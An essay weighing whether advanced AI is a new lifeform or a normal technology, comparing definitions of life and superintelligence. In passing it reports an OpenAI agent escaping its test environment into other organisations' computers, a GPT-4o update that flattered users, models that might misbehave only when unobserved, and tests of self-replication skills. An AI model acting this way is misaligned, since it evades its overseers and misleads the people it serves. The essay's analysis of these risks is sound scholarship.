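# AI as a Superior Lifeform or as a Productivity Technology

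## What the two claims say

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that otherwise take human intelligence, such as writing, proving theorems or planning a journey. People who study and build these systems disagree about what the most capable ones are becoming. Some expect superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at virtually all tasks, and a few of them speak of a new species. Others see a technology like electricity or the internet, which people will continue to control and which will raise productivity over time.

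Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has petitioned for a halt to work on superintelligence, holds the species view most literally. In an October 2026 interview, reported in Ukrainian by InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026), he said that people should regard a superintelligent AI as a new species and not merely as a tool. He argued that a species is essentially something that maintains its own complexity and copies itself, and that an AI can certainly copy itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used similar words a month earlier. In a post quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he wrote that even if companies learn to control such systems, they will have created "a new artificial species of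 superintelligences" that obeys a handful of people. In November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reported.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, named the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a general-purpose technology that people and institutions can control. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use and that changes how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as "normal", and they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

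These statements contradict each other less than one might expect. The species Kokotajlo describes obeys its owners. Wang makes no claim about life, and in the same post he urges the industry to build "a technology" that leaves people with more power over their lives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses both vocabularies within a few sentences of *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026). He calls AI a technology and a tool, then adds that continued success makes it more likely that the tool "itself becomes independent". Each side is making several claims at once, and the two answers don't exclude each other, so asking whether AI is a lifeform or a technology doesn't help much.

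### What a frontier AI system is

The systems in dispute are computer programs built around a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. A company tunes those values on huge quantities of text, code and images until the network predicts such material well, then trains it further on tasks whose results people or other programs can score. Engineers do not write the resulting abilities line by line, which is what Clark means when he calls the technology "more grown than made". The finished network is a set of files that does nothing until someone runs it on chips in a data centre, where a company can run one copy or thousands at once.

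An AI agent takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal, with little human input between steps, unlike the chatbots most people know, which answer a question and stop. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, from July 2026, Tegmark described an agent that OpenAI had been testing. He said it worked on its task for four and a half days, broke out of the company's test environment onto the internet and got into the computers of four other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Tegmark concluded that people should think of such agents as "an alien type of being" with goals of their own. But he also said the agent did all this to finish a task OpenAI had given it, so the example is weaker evidence that agents have their own goals than he suggests.

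AI systems have impressive but uneven abilities. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, a November 2026 article that draws on the International AI Safety Report, describes systems that solve advanced problems in mathematics and science and write code, but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. As an example of the most advanced work, it cites a result Anthropic reported from an unreleased version of its model Claude. While attempting the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, the model improved a related bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the result. AI systems also write code and run experiments for the companies that make them, though none has yet developed its own successor without people.

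### A short history of the idea

The idea that machines might succeed humanity is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler proposed that people "are ourselves creating our own successors" and would eventually become "the inferior race". He expected machines to keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly, since machines would need people to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. He then called for the destruction of every machine, in a tone that leaves it unclear how much of the letter he meant. A century later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) considered machines' ability without comparing them to a species. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass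 all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", in a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion". The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), which The New Indian Express' *Mankind's fate at the hinge of history* summarises, again describes AI as a form of life. Bacteria, his Life 1.0, can redesign neither their bodies nor their behaviour. Humans, Life 2.0, can redesign their "software" by learning languages, skills and values. Life 3.0 could redesign its hardware as well. Tegmark sorts living things here by what they can do, so his categories combine a claim about what kind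 of thing an AI is with a claim about how capable it is.

### "Superior lifeform", taken apart

The phrase "superior lifeform" sums up those ideas in two words. It has no clear author and does not appear in the statements quoted above. Hans-Georg Michna (2001) came close in a lecture at a conference in Berlin, where he considered what would follow if humanity created "a superior life form". Anyone who uses the phrase makes a claim about rank ("superior") and kind ("lifeform"), and usually also about time, by adding that the lifeform is coming.

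The claim about rank is the most ambiguous, because "superior" has at least three senses. It can mean more able, which is what Good meant. A thing can be more able at one task or at nearly all of them, and Tegmark points out that the pocket calculator he owned at ten was far better at multiplication than he would ever be. It can also mean better at surviving and spreading. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, meant something like this when he told a newspaper, in remarks that Fortune repeated, that building very smart machines with "their own preservation goals" would be like creating a competitor to humanity. Finally, it can mean worth more morally, so that a superior being's interests should outweigh a person's when the two conflict.

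Something can be superior in one of these senses without being superior in the others. Bacteria have outlasted countless cleverer animals, and a chess program that beats every human player still ceases to exist when its owner deletes it. Few people believe that a brilliant person's life counts for more than an ordinary person's, and anyone who thinks that a brilliant machine's would count for more needs a separate argument. People can easily miss this, partly because they confuse being worth more with behaving better. Butler's machines surpass people in power and also in "that moral quality of self-control". A column in the Daily Hampshire Gazette similarly combines the two in a single sentence, which describes machines as already physically and intellectually superior and predicts that superintelligence will be "vastly superior in moral and ethical judgment". Even if that prediction came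 true, the machine's good judgment would not show that it mattered more than the people it judged.

Serious writers connect the senses, but they need extra premises to do it, and they choose different ones. Tegmark infers dominance from ability: humans are outside the cages at the zoo because "it tends to be the smarter species that dominates". The columnist Majid Rafizadeh, in *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, infers kindness from ability. He observes that humans evolved under scarcity and tribal competition, suggests that an artificial mind need not inherit the resulting drives, and thinks that very intelligent people tend to be kind. Neither inference is safe. Tegmark's relies on animals that all evolved to survive and reproduce, and we cannot assume that a machine would have those drives. Rafizadeh's relies on a personal impression of clever people. Even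 a very high score on a test of ability would not decide between the two inferences.

"Superior" is also a problematic word to apply to a lifeform, because biology has no general ranking of species. Kelly (2017) calls the ladder that leads from fish up through reptiles and mammals to humans "thoroughly unscientific". He prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis in which life begins at the centre of a disk and branches outwards, so that every species alive today sits on the rim. One species on the rim can be faster, more numerous or better at arithmetic than another, but none ranks higher overall.

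Calling AI a lifeform is a claim about what kind of thing it is, and whether that claim is true depends on the definition of life. Here, a lifeform is anything that meets a stated definition of life, either biological or functional (based on what a thing does rather than what it consists of). Tegmark's functional definition has little to do with intelligence, since a microbe that maintains its complexity and copies itself meets it as well as any superintelligence would.

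"Arrival" is a claim about time, and nobody can check it without a threshold. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast "We're now, like, in the singularity", meaning roughly the point at which AI begins to improve itself beyond human ability to follow. Insights' *The Singularity Has Arrived* also reports the view of researchers who disagree because human engineers still design, train and evaluate the models. They and Altman may not differ much over the facts. People also use different thresholds for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means an AI about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. Tegmark sets the bar at doing everything as well as a well-educated human and told Democracy Now! that nobody had reached it. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan has argued at times that something like AGI may already exist, according to Mounk in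 *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, but Kaplan considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow.

So each part can be true without the rest. A superintelligence might arrive next year without being alive. A laboratory might build an artificial organism that feeds, grows and divides but is no more intelligent than yeast. A self-copying program with no intelligence might be impossible to eradicate. Machines might also surpass people at everything, but not until 2150. Wang would then be wrong about the date, although Good was right about the machine.

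### Two strengths of the opposing view

The strong form of "It's just a technology" is the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology with very large effects, spread over decades. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's position, and people often mistake it for indifference. In July 2026, Narayanan told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that the change may be on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions, but he denied that it will happen in "a year or two". The delay comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, including the changes organisations make to use it. Mounk replied that speed and scale are different questions, and that something as large as electricity still sounds rather abnormal. He has a point about the word "normal", and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that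 "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world.

The modest form of the claim is that AI will add a little to productivity and otherwise leave the economy much as it was. Economists would look for this gain in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. The historian Lee Vinsel (2026) takes a similar tone in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, where he finds the way people are taking up AI so normal that it is "boring even". His subject is adoption, however, and ordinary adoption can still lead to a large effect.

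Evidence for one form is easily taken as evidence for the other. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) noted in May that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent. He thought this fitted the normal-technology case. It does, but it also fits the modest version and a superintelligence that is two years away. The figures count against the view that AI has already transformed the economy, but they barely change the case for the other positions.

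### Coherent, possible, likely

A claim is coherent if someone can define its terms without contradiction and some observation would count for or against it. It is possible if nothing known about the world excludes it, and likely only if the evidence favours it over the alternatives. The claim that a machine could run for ever without fuel is coherent, because anyone can describe such a machine and explain how to check for one, but it is impossible because physics rules it out. In his paper, Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his failed forecast does not make his definition incoherent or show that such a machine cannot exist.

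No observation can count for or against "AI is becoming a superior lifeform" until the speaker says what "superior" means and defines life. If "superior" means "more able" and life is defined, the claim can be tested. The moral sense is harder to test. The speaker would first have to name what makes a being matter, such as a capacity to suffer, and argue for that choice before any fact about a machine could count. Wang's description of superintelligence as "1,000 times smarter" than humans has a similar problem, because nobody has a unit for measuring how many times smarter one thing is than another. People could check his other prediction, that AI could soon contribute more to progress in nearly every field than the best humans do.

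It must also be possible for evidence to count against the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", an objection to the concept itself that doesn't depend on growth figures. They present their own thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction and a recommendation, and they acknowledge that many readers find its core almost tautological. If every pace of change short of catastrophe counted as normal, nothing could count against the view. They did try to make predictions that would show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they limit these to the foreseeable future and say only "We do not know" about what comes later.

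Once the terms are defined, the disagreement is about four empirical questions: how large the economic effect is and how fast it comes, how far AI abilities exceed human ones, whether AI can speed up its own improvement, and whether it acts on aims that nobody gave it. A person can agree with Tegmark on some of these and with Narayanan on others.

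## The case that AI is a new form of life

In *A New Form Of Life* (2026), William Haseltine, a former professor at Harvard Medical School who has founded several biotechnology companies, argues that people are creating a second form of life in data centres. He defines life by four properties: reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment. The definition doesn't mention carbon, cells, a nervous system or pain, so anything with the four properties counts as alive, and he thinks AI systems have them all.

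Yeni Özgür Politika's *Yapay zeka ikinci yaşam formu mu?*, a Turkish-language summary of the essay, explains how he matches each property to a fact about AI. Engineers can copy a trained model's weights (the adjustable values of its neural network) onto new hardware within minutes, which he compares to cell division. Variants arise because developers use different designs, data and training methods, sometimes with unplanned results. Developers keep the variants that do their tasks well and drop the others. The systems need electricity to run.

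Haseltine argues that something can be alive even if it depends on human-built hardware, which many people would dispute, and gives the example of a virus. A chemist can synthesise a virus's genome, but it does nothing on its own. Inside a cell, it directs the cell's machinery to make copies, errors accumulate and some variants persist. People also need air, food and a tolerable temperature, so Haseltine regards a data centre as one more environment on which a living thing can depend.

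He is right that dependence alone doesn't disqualify something from being alive. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter on life and computation, also points out that life can never be self-sufficient, because it needs energy and matter from outside. But the virus is a risky example, because biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. Mariscal's *Life*, an encyclopedia entry on the philosophical debate, reports that some people count virus particles as living, others don't, and a third camp thinks they live only inside an infected cell and are like seeds outside it.

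Other writers reach Haseltine's conclusion from different starting points. In *Kunstig intelligens er en ny form for liv*, Breivik (2026) describes information as a physical pattern that solves a problem by fitting another pattern, as a key opens a door that would otherwise take great force to break down. DNA has copied such patterns for billions of years, brains later began to store and process them, and artificial neural networks have now moved learning outside the brain. Breivik argues that if human culture and technology are part of evolution, so is AI. In *AI Is Life*, the astrobiologist Sara Walker makes the broader claim that technology in general is life because it comes from a lineage of selection.

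Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria, who runs the Spanish AI company Sherpa.ai, proposes a different test in Infobae's *Por qué la inteligencia artificial está redefiniendo lo que entendemos por vida* (2026). He thinks a living system must predict, act autonomously and tend to preserve its own existence, all at the same time. Early assistants such as Siri could only predict, but he believes some current systems are beginning to show all three traits. His test leaves out reproduction, which comes first on Haseltine's list, so even people who think AI is alive, or nearly so, disagree about what life is.

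### Rival definitions

Haseltine claims that AI is alive by "any working definition that draws on biology", but the best-known working definition excludes it. In 1994 a panel convened by NASA proposed that life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". A language model is not a chemical system in this sense, because it remains the same model when engineers move it to a different kind of chip.

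We shouldn't put much weight on the word "chemical", though. According to Mariscal, the astronomer Carl Sagan worried that biochemical definitions were "Earth chauvinism". The chemist Robert Shapiro, whom Uribe-Etxebarria cites, asked how we would define a mammal if the only one we knew were a zebra. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe*, which proposes a broader concept for astrobiology, compares searching for life with NASA's definition to playing darts by aiming only at the bullseye. Even Steven Benner, a chemist who defends the definition in *Q&A*, says scientists would revise it at once if they met talking beings made of pure energy. They keep the word "chemical" because they don't believe such beings could exist.

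"Self-sustaining" is more important for AI. Benner explains that the panel meant a living thing may need food but must not need an intelligent being, such as a gardener or a keeper, to provide it. Language models depend on many people to keep them running.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed a definition of life that requires neither evolution nor reproduction. They defined living things by autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes, including the boundary between the system and its surroundings. For example, a cell's enzymes make the molecules of its membrane, the membrane holds the enzymes together so that they can keep working, and the cell replaces both as they wear out.

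This idea is close to metabolism, which *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* describes in general terms as using free energy to turn matter outside a system into matter inside it. Electricity changes the state of the chips that run a language model, but the model does not turn anything into new chips. Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* likewise contrasts organisms, which harness energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, with current AI systems, which only pursue ends that someone else has assigned.

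In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine like itself. His answer was a constructor that can build whatever a description specifies, a copier, a controller that runs them both, and a description of the whole machine. The constructor follows the description as instructions for building the new machine, and then the copier duplicates the description without interpreting it and places the duplicate in the new machine. If an error changes the description, the offspring inherit the change, so such machines can evolve. Antikythera treats self-construction as the minimum for a stable life form, though von Neumann was describing self-reproduction and did not offer this as a definition of life.

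The table applies all four accounts to a deployed language model, one that a company has trained and now offers to customers.

| | Deployed language model | Haseltine | NASA definition | Autopoiesis | Von Neumann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people or machines copy | The file of weights | Satisfied | A file is not a chemical system | Copying is irrelevant | Fails: a copy must include the machinery |
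| Who copies it | Engineers, using ordinary software | Satisfied if anyone may do it | No stated requirement | Irrelevant | Fails: the machine must build its own copy |
| Where variation comes from | Developers' choices of data, design and training, plus chance | Satisfied | Satisfied | Irrelevant | Optional: changes in the description |
| Who selects | Developers, then customers | Satisfied if anyone may do it | Satisfied if breeding counts | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
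| Who supplies energy and repair | Power companies, technicians and chip makers | Satisfied: energy may come from outside | Fails: the model needs keepers | Fails: the system must make its own parts | Energy and raw parts may come from outside |
| Result | | Alive | Not alive | Not alive | Not self-reproducing |

Only Haseltine's definition makes the model alive, and it is unclear what the living thing would be, because no single thing has all four of his properties. A file of weights gets copied but uses no energy while it sits on a disk. A running copy uses energy but leaves no offspring. A series of successively improved models varies and undergoes selection, but the series itself doesn't run on anything. In a bacterium, the same individual feeds and divides.

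NASA's definition has a milder version of this problem. The paper *The essence of life* objects that the definition conflates two subjects, because an individual sustains itself but only a lineage evolves. Mules, for example, are obviously alive, but they are usually sterile and so have no part in future evolution. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, defends Darwinian definitions against this example, but Pierce (2020), in *Life's mechanism*, thinks that heredity and selection reveal little about whether something is alive now. He points out that a man who can no longer reproduce after a vasectomy is still alive. If Pierce is right, a family of AI models could evolve for a century without any of them being alive.

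### Computer viruses, firms and car models

A good definition of life should include the things that are clearly alive and exclude the things that clearly aren't, which is hard to achieve. Mariscal notes that fire processes energy, and that prions, which are misfolded proteins, can evolve. Haseltine's definition excludes fire, because fire spreads and consumes fuel but doesn't pass on variations to the fires it starts. The definition is less successful at excluding manufactured goods.

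Haseltine writes that a living system "reproduces, creates variants, selects from among those variants" and uses energy to do so. Taken literally, this excludes language models, because developers do the copying and selecting. It also excludes finches, since a finch doesn't decide which finches will survive a drought. The definition works better if it doesn't require a system to do these things itself.

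But by that standard, a car model is also alive. Factories produce copies, engineers introduce variants, buyers favour some variants over others, and the whole process consumes energy. A firm fits even better because it carries out more of these processes itself. A restaurant chain opens new branches, passes on its recipes and rules with local changes, closes branches that lose money, and pays for its own electricity and repairs. A computer virus also copies itself. Its authors, and sometimes the program itself, change its code, and antivirus software removes the versions it detects.

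Haseltine could accept all these cases, as Walker presumably would. That position is consistent, but it makes "AI is alive" a much less interesting claim, because car models such as the Volkswagen Golf would be alive too. Alternatively, he could require a system to cause its own copying. Influenza would still qualify, because the cell that copies the virus follows instructions in the viral genome. Cars would not qualify, and neither would today's language models, because the command that copies a file of weights would copy a file of random numbers just as well. The contents of the weights affect copying only by making people want to copy them.

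Some software fits Haseltine's definition better than a language model does. In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program in which smaller programs copied themselves and competed for processing power. To the researchers' surprise, parasites evolved that used other programs' copying code, and then defences against the parasites evolved. Proponents of "strong artificial life" think such programs could literally be alive. Their opponents reply that simulating life doesn't create it, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. The dispute is still open, but language models are poor evidence for the strong view because they don't copy themselves as Ray's programs did.

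### The comparison with crops

The fact that people copy and select AI isn't enough to show that it isn't alive. Banana plants are alive, even though the ordinary supermarket banana has no working seeds and growers have to plant shoots or laboratory-grown tissue from existing plants. Growers also choose which varieties to grow.

Unlike a language model, a banana plant builds and repairs itself after people plant it. It uses water, carbon dioxide and sunlight to grow leaves, and replaces them when a storm tears them off. A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them or the disk fails. So crops defeat the objection that AI needs humans to copy it, but they also show this difference between living things and AI.

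Crops are also a problem for NASA's definition. A tomato plant in a heated greenhouse gets its water and nutrients from a grower, but it would be very odd to call it less alive than one outdoors. The requirement of being self-sustaining makes more sense for a kind of organism than for each individual. Unlike tomatoes, though, language models have no wild ancestors that lived without human care.

However, ancestry should not be a condition of life. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* points out that if a lifeform must have an evolutionary history, then building one from scratch is a contradiction. But if chemists made a cell out of simple molecules and it fed, grew and divided, it would be alive even though it had no parents. An AI could in principle become alive in the same way, by acquiring the right abilities.

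One option is to stop using "life" on its own. Mariscal reports that there may be thousands of competing definitions, with no consensus in sight, and he considers treating metabolic life and evolutionary life as separate concepts. Language models would then be at most a domesticated case of evolutionary life, and would not be metabolically alive. I don't expect further argument about the word "life" to settle much more than this.

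### The argument from natural selection

Natural selection can act on things that aren't alive, so one of the most worrying arguments about AI evolution doesn't depend on any of these definitions. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and, with colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and spread more or less widely because of those traits. AI models vary, developers build new ones from what worked in old ones, and some spread much further than others.

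Hendrycks then argues that companies and governments that hand more work to AI may outperform those that hold back, and that this competition would, over time, lead people to build an ecosystem of competing AIs that is hard to control. He expects selection to favour "selfish" traits, meaning traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without having a motive. One of his examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable systems, which gives people less control over the systems' inner workings.

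The natural reply is that developers and customers do the selecting, and they want useful products. Wheat is an encouraging precedent. Wild wheat scatters its seed when ripe. Early farmers gathered and replanted grain from ears that kept their seed, and over many generations the crop largely lost the ability to spread without help. Selection by humans made wheat dependent on them, but it also made wheat successful, and the crop now covers more than 200 million hectares.

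Farming also shows that selection can produce unwanted traits. Some strains of barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, have come to look very much like young rice because farmers weeding by hand pulled up the plants they could recognise and left those that passed for rice. In the same way, developers who reject every model that visibly misbehaves could end up with models that misbehave only when nobody is looking. Customers can also reward traits that aren't good for them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. When the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT some months later, in August, many users complained that they missed its warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

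Selection for usefulness doesn't guarantee safety, but Hendrycks's stronger claim, that AIs will be fitter than humans, needs more support than the conditions for selection provide. A language model spreads only if people decide to run it, whereas humans don't need an AI's permission to reproduce. As long as that is true, a model's fitness depends largely on human preferences, and governments can change what succeeds, as they did when crash-test rules made dangerous cars harder to sell. Hendrycks's best response is that people might each choose what benefits them and still collectively lose control of AI. That could happen, but it depends on competition and regulation, which evolutionary theory can't predict.

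### Whether AI can copy itself

The situation would change if AI systems could spread without anyone's permission. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing capacity and setting up a working copy on another machine. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

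That is a very fast rise, but the tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute cautions that success there doesn't mean a model could replicate itself under real conditions. One reason is that a real attempt would require several skills in sequence. If it took five steps, each with an independent 60% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only about 8% of the time. The odds would be better if the agent could retry failed steps and worse if it faced alert defenders. A copy of a leading model also needs expensive chips and a lot of power, so it would be harder to hide than an ordinary computer virus. However, the figures end in 2025, and models have become more capable since.

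If a model copied itself in the wild, engineers would no longer be copying it, which would remove one objection to calling AI alive. It would resemble a computer virus with far greater abilities. It still wouldn't make or repair its own hardware, so it would fail the test of autopoiesis, and it would fall short of von Neumann's machine unless it also controlled something like a chip factory. These shortcomings wouldn't make it less dangerous, and society would have to deal with it whether or not biologists called it alive.

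### The idea of a worthy successor

Some technologists expect AI to take over from humanity and think this could be good. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recounts an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about humanity's fate, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who treats other life forms as inferior because they are made of silicon rather than carbon. Musk has told a similar story himself, but Page has said little about it in public. Musk had already expressed this fear on Twitter in 2014, writing that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

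Page is right that it would be arbitrary to dismiss a being's interests only because of what it is made of. But philosophers such as Peter Singer, who popularised the word "speciesism", use it to criticise people who ignore animal suffering, and their argument relies on the fact that animals can suffer. Page would need a comparable fact about machines.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, presents it as close to inevitable that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will succeed humanity as it is now. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that humanity has no unified view about how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could see these successors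 as their offspring. His last premise again rests on the assumption that greater ability leads to dominance. Even if all four premises were true, they would only show that succession will happen, and people can have good reasons to regret or resist a likely outcome.

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, popularised the phrase "worthy successor" to describe an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future in their place. He thinks such a successor would have to be conscious, and also autopoietic in a broad sense, meaning that it would keep expanding its own abilities. An AI that merely outcompeted humans would not meet this standard.

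This is an improvement on the evolutionary version of the argument, because fitness doesn't establish moral worth. Influenza is good at surviving and spreading, but nobody thinks it should replace people. Being alive doesn't establish much worth either. As Mariscal observes, most people don't mind killing bacteria to keep things clean, and life often seems to matter only when it comes with something else, such as sentience. Even if a machine did matter morally, a believer in worthy successors would still have to explain why this would justify replacing people rather than sharing the world with them.

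Being alive also doesn't imply being conscious. Few people think that yeast has experiences, and Haseltine deliberately leaves pain out of his definition. Yet according to Yeni Özgür Politika's summary, he claims that a machine's "emotions and consciousness" would survive the replacement of its parts. His four properties give no reason to think a machine would have emotions or consciousness in the first place. People still dispute whether Anthropic's Claude is conscious, and the number of copies of it can't settle the question.

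The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. This would help Haseltine if AI were alive in Seth's sense, because AI might then meet a condition for consciousness. But Seth means biological life, and a language model has no metabolism, even if it counts as alive under a definition that doesn't require one.

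## The case that superintelligence is a coherent idea

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Such an intellect could run on one computer, a network of them or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and it would not have to be alive or conscious.

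An idea can be coherent even if it is defined with vague terms like "much smarter" and "practically every". Nobody can say exactly what height makes a person tall, but most professional basketball players clearly are. A harder problem is that some tasks limit how well anyone can do. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can be much better at it than a careful ten-year-old. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky solves this by requiring a superintelligence to be, in every cognitive domain, either far better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

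Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but they are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a conversation. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, gives a similar example about the retailer Target. An employee can stop a shoplifter as quickly as anyone else could, but the company had decided months or years earlier to have someone there. In the book, Bostrom did allow for a collective form of superintelligence. This matters for AI because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and it would be odd if their status as a superintelligence depended on whether we counted them as one mind or many.

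### A bar with a date

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is the fullest recent attempt to make the idea precise. It sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the level of the median human. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. This definition excludes AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins.

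Genewein and colleagues also specify how large the groups are, comparing them to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They say an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so about ten times faster. In ten years, 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the ASI would have to do better in about a year.

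This bar is much higher than Bostrom's. An AI that was a far better physicist than any living person would meet his standard for physics, but might still make less progress than all physicists together. Two people could therefore agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is a superintelligence, but they could trace the disagreement to their definitions.

### A formula for intelligence

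Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, had earlier tried to define intelligence itself. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, including a person or an AI system. Legg and Hutter then expressed each part of the sentence mathematically.

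They began with "achieve goals". The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The score of an agent π in an environment μ is its expected total reward, written V(π, μ).

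The score needs a rule for comparing early rewards with later ones. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so they don't have to choose a cutoff. Rewards must then eventually shrink, at a rate set by each environment, and every score lies between 0 and 1.

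Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" includes every environment that a computer program could simulate, even if chance plays a part in it. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate the principle with a question from an intelligence test: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Almost everyone answers 10, but a more complicated formula also produces those four numbers and then gives 58, and the evidence alone cannot rule it out.

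To measure simplicity they use Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros is simple in this sense because a very short program can print it. A typical random string of the same length is complex, because no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is the sum of its weighted scores:

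Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Breadth matters a great deal in this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reprogrammed it. A very basic program that records which actions have succeeded after which observations would score higher than Deep Blue, because nearly every environment contains some pattern that the program could exploit this way.

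### Three tasks and two agents

A toy example with invented scores shows how the formula works and what its main weakness is. Suppose that only three tasks exist: one that rewards an agent for doing the opposite of what it did last time, the coin game, and chess. The shortest programs for them are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic easy. There are two agents, one that learns simple patterns and one that specialises in chess.

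| | Weight | Pattern learner | Chess specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating actions | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Coin game | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted total | | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Total if alternating and chess swap weights | | 0.30 | 0.61 |

The pattern learner's total is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8, or about 0.56, so it ranks above the specialist. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with chess as a built-in command, chess might have the shortest program of the three. If chess and alternating actions swap weights, the specialist ranks well above the pattern learner, although neither agent has changed.

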